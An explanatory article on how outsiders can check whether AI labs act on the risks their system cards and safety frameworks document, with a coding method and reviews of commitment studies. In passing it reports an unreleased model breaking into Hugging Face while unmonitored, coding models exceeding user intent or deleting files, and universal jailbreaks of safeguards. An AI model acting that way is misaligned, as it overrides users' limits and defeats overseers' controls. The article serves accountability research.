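# Do AI labs act on the risks they document? How to check safety reports against what was done

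## What do AI labs publish about safety, and what would following through mean?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products. Outsiders have few other sources of information, since most of the testing happens inside the company, on models that nobody else has used yet. When a lab reports that a model might help somebody make a weapon, or that it does things its user never asked for, readers usually want to know whether the lab changed anything in response.

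### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report a lab writes and publishes with a model, normally at release. It sometimes includes results from outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. It reports how often they produce disallowed content, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's training to refuse), how they handle health questions, and to what extent they have the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks.

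Safety reports descend from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document accompanying a trained model and covering its intended uses, measured performance and limits. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) still treat that proposal as the conceptual baseline. They compared the documents for five leading models and found large differences in scope and depth. They also scored 50 models for completeness, using three language models to judge whether the public documents covered each topic in detail, in passing or not at all. The documents lost the most points on deception. These scores measure whether a lab wrote about a danger, so a lab could get full marks for its section on deception without making its model any less deceptive.

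Mamirov and colleagues also observe that labs rarely update their documents when they change a model or add a safety measure, so a fix made after release may not appear on the card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is one exception. OpenAI keeps a change log for the card and, on 3 August 2026, almost four weeks after publication, added results from an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

A safety framework is a lab's standing policy for models that do not exist yet. It lists which capabilities count as dangerous, at what level (the threshold), and what the lab must do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework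 in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy.

One lab can have two frameworks with different thresholds for harm, so anyone who asks whether it broke its own rules has to specify which framework they mean. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, uses a definition that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

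A risk report assesses risks at intervals rather than accompanying a launch. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), has sections on the reports' contents, redactions and external review. Anthropic notes in its change log that, since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with an oversight role at the company, can ask for an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

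OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Model Report. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, their capabilities have not materially changed or a stronger model is due within a month. An unchanged report may mean that OpenAI considered an update and found nothing to add.

System cards in particular come late. By the day of release, the lab's own staff may have been using the model for some time (internal deployment), and the training that produced it is largely over. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called fully rigorous documentation of this kind an aspiration and said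 it was still working on a framework for it.

### From a test result to a release

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out each step from test to decision, and shows where in that process records are created and who can read them. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to replace the framework.

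The central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Before a release, staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs a "deep dive", which can mean staged attacks by experts or a laboratory study. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

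The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts the residual risk, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

| Step | Record inside OpenAI | What OpenAI undertakes to publish |
|---|---|---|
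| Capability tests | Capabilities Report | Scope of testing and results for each tracked category |
| Threshold decision | The group's decision and reasoning | No separate record, though the system card normally gives the level |
| Check on safeguards | Safeguards Report | Information on safeguards, if the model is beyond a High threshold |
| Advisory group's recommendation | Recommendation and reasoning; employees can request a summary | Nothing specific |
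| Leadership's decision | Acceptance of residual risk | Reasoning for the deployment decision |
| Board oversight | Whatever reports the committee asks for | Nothing specific |

OpenAI also reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes. The most important row for an outsider is probably the advisory group's recommendation. Readers of a system card learn that OpenAI released the model and some of the reasons, but they may not learn whether the group advised releasing it, advised against it, or asked for a safeguard that leadership then declined.

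The commitment to publish leaves another, less obvious gap because it covers "major deployments". If a test result leads a lab to quietly retrain a model or drop it, the lab may never publish a system card that mentions the result. Unless the lab discloses such cases another way, the public record will overrepresent concerns that did not stop a deployment, and a reader who counts only system cards will underestimate how often concerns had an effect.

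Outsiders also can't easily tell who carries out the steps. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the framework does not list them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded its Preparedness team. The written procedure is the same whichever account is right.

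### Rules, findings and promises

In these documents, a lab can commit to a rule (if a model reaches this threshold, the lab will do that), report a finding (the model does this), or promise later work. The three often appear within a few pages of each other, and each needs a different check.

Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It then needs tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, the 2025 rules require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

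Following through on a rule means taking the required step by the required time. For example, Anthropic reports that it activated the safeguards of ASL-3, a tier in its policy, for the relevant models in May 2025. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. From then on, outsiders could ask what the rule required and whether OpenAI did it.

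It is usually easier to check whether a lab applied the safeguards a threshold requires than whether it was right about which models reached that threshold. OpenAI treats test scores as one input to a "holistic judgment", so a reader may be able to confirm that a safeguard exists but have no way to tell whether a model placed just below a threshold belonged there. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that Openai's change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. Relaxing safeguards would therefore breach the framework only if OpenAI failed to meet one of these conditions, for example by not announcing the change.

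OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that the models go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Documenting this concern does not by itself oblige the company to act. Following through here means that the company takes and records an action in response, such as changing the model, restricting its use, delaying its release or accepting the risk with stated reasons, and that later evidence shows whether the action worked.

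During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had not been running its monitoring on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI then made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at Sol's level and above, which requires roughly 20% more computing. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This is a recorded action, but evidence that it had dealt with the risk would be a test, preferably run by somebody else, in which the alerts arrived in time and the model was stopped.

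Promises are the easiest to lose track of, because the evidence of whether a lab kept them appears in a different document. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts of unsafe output for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method. It says it will prioritise being able to do so in future cards, and readers can check the next card to see whether it did. Anthropic collects such promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that, as GovAI points out, the company expressly does not treat as hard commitments. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had achieved two goals, launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, it kept these promises as worded, but the goals were modest in that a lab can meet the goal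 of launching a project just by starting it.

Some promises appear in frameworks and look like rules. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. Judging whether OpenAI kept that promise requires finding out whether the new text came out between those dates and deciding how strong a commitment "expect" is.

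### Releasing a model with a known flaw

Releasing a model with a known flaw is not in itself a failure to follow through. Labs find problems in every model they test seriously, so every release would fail a standard that ruled out known flaws, and nobody could use it to tell releases apart. The frameworks allow for some remaining risk, which is why OpenAI makes the person in a named role responsible for accepting it.

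The GPT-5.6 card has a small, clear example of a recorded action. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to label the results. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, a relative increase of 40%. OpenAI called the increase notable, judged the absolute rate low, concluded that the model met its safety bar, and released it. This counts as a recorded action because OpenAI named the regression and gave a reason for accepting it. OpenAI gives no figure for the bar in that passage, so nobody outside the company can check that 0.07% falls below it. But readers can dispute the stated reason, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had released the model without comment.

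Acceptance can also come with conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that released models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards before release, although they had not shown that the danger was real. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is more useful than a bare "we judged the risk low", because later events can show that the reasoning no longer holds.

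### No recorded action and no action

An outsider may never see that written justification, for example. Suppose somebody reads a concern in a system card, searches everything the lab has published since, and finds nothing about it. They have learned only that there is no public record of action. The lab may have fixed the problem in the next round of training without mentioning it, accepted the risk in an internal memo, or started work that isn't finished. It may also have done nothing, and an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

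ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, from November 2026, gives direct evidence that unpublished records exist. It reports that OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators, flagged behaviours and "intervention records", a log of actions that is not open to the public.

Labs shouldn't always get the benefit of the doubt when they don't report a fix. They like to publicise their fixes, so silence about one that would be easy to mention and flattering to the company is some evidence that there was none. That evidence is stronger the more likely the lab was to publish if it had acted. If OpenAI undertakes to report its safeguards for a model beyond High and the card has no such section, the omission is strong evidence. Silence is very weak evidence if the fix concerned the security of the model's weights, because publishing details could help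 an attacker.

The public record also changes. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. If they hold up, the case may bring out records of what OpenAI did about each incident, and some entries now marked "no recorded action" will need correcting to show whether the company acted. Such entries should therefore include a date and a list of the places searched.

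## How can an outsider trace a documented concern to an action?

The simplest way to keep such entries is a table with one row for each documented concern. To fill it in, an outsider saves the documents, extracts the concerns, writes down what would count as a response to each one, searches for that response, codes the results, and asks a second person to repeat some of the coding. Each step comes from company audits or from content analysis, which means coding texts by fixed rules. The combination is new here, so it has no track record.

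### From documents to rows

Labs edit documents after publishing them, so the first step is to save dated copies. On 24 April 2026, for example, OpenAI added information to its GPT-5.5 system card about the safeguards for customers who use the model through its API, the interface that lets other companies build on it (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who checked only the earlier version would have missed this information.

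In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected successive versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and found nine files that a developer had replaced with different text under the same label. Zhu stored each file with its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if a single character changes, so two people can check that they are reading the same text. Saved copies also matter when a lab takes documents down. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

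The next step is to copy each concern word for word into its own row of a table, with the date, the model and the place in the document. A concern belongs in the table only if the lab itself describes it as a problem, which keeps out the coder's own worries, so a low score that the lab reports without comment doesn't qualify.

Copying the lab's tables as well as its prose is useful because the two can disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved a hacking test called Leaked Token. The card's results table shows that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed the test and GPT-5.2-Codex passed it.

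Deciding where one concern ends and the next begins is harder. A workable rule is to give two problems separate rows if the lab could fix one without fixing the other. Zhu cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's view that the choice of unit shapes a content analysis more than any other decision and is the one readers are least likely to notice.

Before searching, the coder writes down what action would answer each concern, what test would show that the action had worked, and a deadline. Otherwise almost any later change can look like a response. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to promises too vague to check, turning eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four questions, one of which was whether the company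 takes steps to protect children.

Even careful rules need changes once people use them. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria when scorers disagreed, and Zhu issued a second version of the coding rules after the first pass raised six questions. So the coder should date each version of the rules and recheck earlier rows whenever a rule changes.

A written expectation also helps if the lab later reinterprets its own rule. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that its framework's wording on safeguards for internal use was ambiguous and that it had meant something narrower than readers might think. A coder who had already copied the old wording could record both readings.

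### Where to search

An outsider can start with later system cards, then check changelogs and the lab's incident reports. Outside evaluations and court records come next, and they are most useful when the lab has a reason not to mention that a fix failed.

Wang and colleagues used a narrower search. They read the companies' own documents, ran an automated search for every pairing of company and question, and reviewed each link it returned. They set a cutoff date of 31 December 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because a company can then control its own score by deciding what to publish. This is a fair way to compare companies on disclosure, but using it to trace actions would exclude evidence from outsiders who had tested whether a fix worked.

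An outsider should also record searches that find nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks criterion by criterion, prints "No relevant quotes found" under a score when it has no supporting passage, so readers know that somebody looked. In a table of concerns, the entry for an unsuccessful search should list the search terms, the date and the places searched.

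### Coding the outcome

Five codes cover most of what a search can turn up.

| Outcome code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Acted and re-tested | A record shows the action, and a published test or outside check shows that it reduced the risk |
| Acted, by the lab's word only | The lab reports an action, but no published test or outside check shows that it reduced the risk |
| Accepted with reasons | The lab decides to live with the risk and explains why |
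| Deferred | The lab says it will act later |
| No record | A search of the listed places finds none of these |

When two codes seem to fit, the coder uses the weaker one. The coder rechecks deferred rows after each new release, because the lab may have kept its promise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a concern that may qualify for the top code. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting files, when a user edited files the model was working on. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a new test of whether the training had worked. If the new model scores better than its predecessors on that test, the concern counts as acted on and re-tested.

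OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI called the result acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for general conversation. It deferred a different concern in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, where it said it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy (a model's ability to work for long periods without human help) and was working to improve them.

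For GPT-5.5, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it acted on a documented concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets round the model's safeguards on a range of requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

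Alongside the outcome, the coder notes how good the evidence is, on a scale of four levels:

1. The lab states that it acted.
2. The lab publishes figures from a re-test.
3. Somebody outside the lab confirms the result.
4. Somebody independent inspects the lab's internal records.

Claims in the same row can have different levels of evidence. In the GPT-5.5 case, the evidence for the jailbreak is level 3 because the institute found it, but the evidence that OpenAI repaired it is level 1. Outside results that appear only in the lab's own card fall slightly below level 3 because the lab chose what to include.

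The scale measures how hard it would be for the lab to mislead the reader, deliberately or by mistake, not how much the risk fell. An inspector who hasn't tested a monitor might still confirm from internal records that the lab installed it. We would then learn more about the risk from an outside attack on the monitor. Outside tests have limits too, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions the institute's warning that its capability tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get.

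### Checking the coding

The codes involve judgement, so a second person should code a sample of rows. This person needs the documents, the rules and the search record, but shouldn't see the first coder's answers. The two coders then report how often they agreed.

A simple percentage can flatter them. If nearly every row has the same code, two people will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads carefully. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

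$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the coders and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one of Zhu's checks, the coders agreed on whether a change was material in 93% of rows, but alpha was only 0.43 because almost all of those rows were material.

Krippendorff treats agreement of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. When two further coders checked a sample of Zhu's rows, agreement was well above that level on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether the lab had announced it. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". Here, coders will probably disagree most over the first two codes, because they have to decide whether a test really shows that the risk fell. Zhu acknowledges that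 the second coders were all language models. A model can save a lot of time on the first pass, but at least one other human should check a sample.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a lab publishes a system card that documents 20 concerns, and an outsider traces all of them.

| Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|
| Acted and re-tested | 6 |
| Acted, by the lab's word only | 4 |
| Accepted with reasons | 3 |
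| Deferred | 2 |
| No record | 5 |
| Total | 20 |

The strict rate counts only concerns that the lab acted on and re-tested (6/20, or 30%). The lenient rate also counts actions supported only by the lab's word and risks the lab accepted with reasons (13/20, or 65%). Both are worth reporting because the strict rate treats every openly accepted risk as a failure, although a lab can reasonably accept some, while the lenient rate gives full credit for unchecked fixes.

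Twenty rows is a small number, and a confidence interval shows how small. Zhu uses the Wilson interval, which behaves better than the simplest textbook method when there are few cases. For a proportion $p$ out of $n$ rows, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 20$, this comes to 0.33 plus or minus 0.19, or about 15% to 52%. The interval for the lenient rate is about 43% to 82%. If the 20 rows are all the concerns on the card, they aren't a sample from a larger set, so the interval can't describe sampling error in the usual way. It is better to read it as Zhu does for framework revisions, as a statement about the process that produced the rows. On this evidence, the lab might usually close as few as one concern in six or as many as half.

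A second coder might decide that the five rows with no record describe a single problem in five settings. Merging them would leave 16 rows and raise the strict rate to 6/16, or 37.5%, and the lenient rate to 13/16, or 81%, although the lab has done nothing more. Merging the six re-tested rows instead would leave 15 rows and cut the strict rate to 1/15, about 7%.

The rule for splitting rows can change the resulting rate. Zhu's strict measure of unannounced change fell from 64% to 49% when the unit was a section of a framework instead of a single commitment. An outsider should therefore choose the rule before coding, and also publish the rate under at least one other reasonable rule.

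### A real row: OpenAI's cybersecurity forecast

On 18 November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but said it expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". This concern is specific enough to record as a row in a table. Under OpenAI's framework, the corresponding action is to put safeguards against misuse in place before giving outsiders access to a model that reaches the High threshold.

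OpenAI released its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, a month later. On 18 December it repeated the forecast word for word and placed this model below High too. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. A coder who stopped there would have recorded "acted, by the lab's word only" in the row.

On 5 February 2026, 79 days after the original forecast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning scores on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI acted on this concern before the release. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations with a two-stage system, tracked risky behaviour by account, and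 required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

It is less clear how well the safeguards worked. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage of the monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught and 88.8% of the model's replies. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. The UK institute needed about ten hours to find another, which succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests with 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's own testers had worked with earlier models, so their results may not carry over exactly. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks they found were no reason to hold back the release, and said it would fix them.

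Coders could reasonably disagree about this row because nobody wrote down in November what the re-test had to show. OpenAI's figures show that the monitor stops a large share of dangerous requests, which might have been the standard. But attackers still succeeded, so the re-test fails if it had to show that a determined attacker would not. Without a written standard, the weaker code applies, "acted, by the lab's word only". Although the card contains many numbers, OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards reduce the risk enough rests on an internal Safeguards Report, and the public has only a summary.

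Disclosed internal recommendations can partly substitute for a standard written in advance. In the November card, OpenAI took the unusual step of disclosing what its Safety Advisory Group recommended to leadership. The group agreed that the model was below High, then made four further recommendations, and a coder can give each one its own row.

| Recommendation, November 2025 | What the December and February cards contain | Code |
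|---|---|---|
| Make the cyber tests harder | Two new attack scenarios in December and four in February | Acted and re-tested |
| Invest faster in cyber safeguards | The monitor, account tracking and identity checks | Acted, by the lab's word only |
| Make sure outside testers can draw out a model's full abilities | Fuller use of long-running sessions in outside tests | Acted, by the lab's word only |
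| Explore other ways of assessing cyber harm | No reported result | No record |

The first row gets the top code because the figures show that the tests became harder. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed both scenarios that OpenAI added in December but failed all four February scenarios.

The third recommendation concerns compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its memory for one session. In November the security firm Irregular had little time to experiment with it, so its tests may have understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. OpenAI says Irregular ran its December tests with compaction on and allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, but doesn't say how much difference this made.

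The fourth row is debatable. In February OpenAI published a threat model under which cyber risk should be judged by whole hacking campaigns rather than single actions. This may have come from the exploration the group had asked for, but OpenAI doesn't connect the two, and its definition of High still had the same two routes as before. An outsider should also note in the entry that it is based only on these two cards, since the answer may be elsewhere.

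The forecast counts as a failure under the strict rate and a success under the lenient one if an outsider traces it as a single row. Splitting it into four rows gives a strict rate of 25% and a lenient rate of 75%.

OpenAI continued to treat later models as High. In March 2026 it did so for GPT-5.4 Thinking, even though that model passed 73% of the attack scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* lists expanded monitoring and access controls among the protections for that release. In July OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

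Whether OpenAI fixed the February jailbreaks needs a separate row. The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether it did, because that jailbreak may have worked differently.

### How the table can mislead

A lab that discloses more can fail on more rows. OpenAI didn't have to publish the number of jailbreaks its testers found, and if it hadn't, there would be no row about fixing them. If the lab in the invented example had published only ten concerns, including all six that it closed, its strict rate would have been 60% instead of 30%.

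Ranking labs by these rates is therefore risky. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the same 30 questions of all 16 companies, so a company loses points for silence. But a fixed list will miss a danger specific to one model. Comparing a lab with its own earlier record is usually safer, if the number of rows appears next to the rate.

An action that follows a concern may also have had another cause. OpenAI made its cyber tests harder after the advisory group recommended it, but it had already been adding scenarios. It expanded the set from two to five in August 2025 and added four more in November. It would probably have added others in February whatever the group had said. The code for that row records only that OpenAI did what the group recommended. To claim that OpenAI acted because of the recommendation, an outsider would need more evidence, such as a statement from OpenAI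 giving the recommendation as its reason. It helps to note in each row whether the lab itself linked the action to the concern or the coder inferred the link from the subject and the dates.

Some rows may have no record because the company kept its fix confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this trade-off between transparency and security. OpenAI, for example, left details out of its February summary because they might have helped attackers. Wang and colleagues give a zero wherever they find no adequate public evidence. They scored companies lowest on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), a subject on which secrecy is also easy to defend.

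An outsider can show how much undisclosed fixes might matter by calculating the lowest and highest possible rates. In the invented example, the strict rate of 30% is correct if none of the five unrecorded concerns had a tested fix. If all five had one that the lab kept secret, the true rate would be 11/20, or 55%. Security concerns are worth counting separately.

Changes to a test can hide a problem or create the appearance of one. In December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 81.8% of its attack scenarios. In February it reported 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but on a test with 15 scenarios instead of 11. The older model scored only 60% on the longer test, so comparing the 81.8% and 80% figures would hide the newer model's improvement at hacking.

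Comparing the models on the 11 scenarios that both tests share is better, though still imperfect. The older model passed nine of them and the newer one passed ten. The newer model failed only Leaked Token, which OpenAI had changed after GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by an unintended route.

The comparison models can change too. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI warns that figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. An apparent improvement between two cards could therefore come from a new model, a new test or a new baseline.

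Grading is the hardest of these changes to check from outside. OpenAI made a jailbreak test harder for GPT-5.2 by removing examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. It also attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's errors to problems with the grader. Correcting a faulty grader can raise a score and make it more accurate, but loosening a strict grader can also raise the score, making the model look safer than it is. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the disputed answers or have the models being compared graded again under the same rules.

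## What have systematic studies of labs' promises found?

Tracing concerns one at a time is slow, and the large studies so far have looked at something easier to count, the promises labs made to a government or in their own safety frameworks. Researchers look for public evidence that the lab kept a promise, score how firmly it is worded, or check whether the lab has since changed it.

### The White House commitments

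In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights and watermark generated images. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang and colleagues assessed the companies from outside with their 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

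The companies scored about 52% on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared first place with 83%, Google had 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed two months later.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The score covered three questions: whether a company describes its cybersecurity for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits who can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had little to protect. Others may have had protections they didn't disclose, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

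High scores can be misleading too. Companies did best on watermarking, with 92%, but many got full marks because they made no image or audio models, so the promise didn't apply to them. All 16 got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium that a US federal agency had set up. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was no more specific than "protecting children".

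They were stricter about some of the companies' own claims, and denied Meta and Salesforce a point each. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but the question was whether it shared information that wasn't public. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

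A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. A company that had been attacking its own models for years before July 2023 gets the same credit as one that started because it had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, for instance after six months, partly so that readers can tell what a company changed from what it would have done anyway. Their ranking is now out of date, since it describes what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

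### What the frameworks commit labs to

The White House commitments were three pages long and applied almost unchanged to very different companies. Safety frameworks are longer and each lab writes its own, so it should be easier to hold a lab to its framework. In December 2025 the risk-management group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a lab identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. SaferAI scores each criterion from 0 to 100%, and gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

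Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational, so low scores are to be expected. But a lab that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most labs could score much higher by adopting what other labs' frameworks already contain. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

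Labs have written in some detail about how they will decide whether to go ahead with a model, but much less about how anyone would find out afterwards whether the safeguards worked. Ten of the twelve labs scored at least 50% on describing how they make that decision. Scores were lower on the criteria most relevant to follow-through, which are about checking safeguards once they are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI did best on committing to monitor whether their safeguards still work, with 43% each, and six labs scored 10% or less. Ten labs scored 10% or less on letting outsiders repeat the stress tests of their safeguards. No lab committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

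Google DeepMind and xAI replaced their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind went from saying it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) to saying they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also started allowing itself to weigh a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

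SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, but it didn't conclude that either lab had become less careful. A lab may be correcting a badly calibrated promise, or tightening its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes.

SaferAI acknowledges that its scores have the same limitation. They will be too low for a lab with strong internal practices but a thin framework, and too high for one that breaks its detailed promises. Outsiders can't tell these labs apart without independent audits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as the leading developers. One explanation it offers is that companies find it easier to publish ambitious commitments when they are under less pressure to carry them out. If so, some of the highest scores may be for commitments that companies haven't yet had to fulfill.

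### Counting unannounced changes

SaferAI could compare versions for only two labs, whereas Zhu compared them for all seven developers that had published at least two versions. Comparing versions matters for judging follow-through because anyone who checks a lab only against its current rules will miss earlier changes, including promises the lab has dropped.

Zhu's collection, from September 2026, holds 43 framework files, nine related documents, and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Zhu traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 rows. Zhu counts as a commitment any statement that binds the lab to a practice, however weakly, so "we may" counts as well as "we must".

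A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the lab discloses, and to whom
- what follows from a result

Zhu therefore counts changing "will" to "may" as material, but not renumbering a section. Dropping an item from a list is also material if the list starts with "including", because Zhu treats such a list as defining what the promise covers, but not if it starts with "for example".

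For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the lab's own explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Code | What changed | What the lab told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta used to rule out releasing a model above its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release with safeguards. | The change log gives the old rule and the new one |
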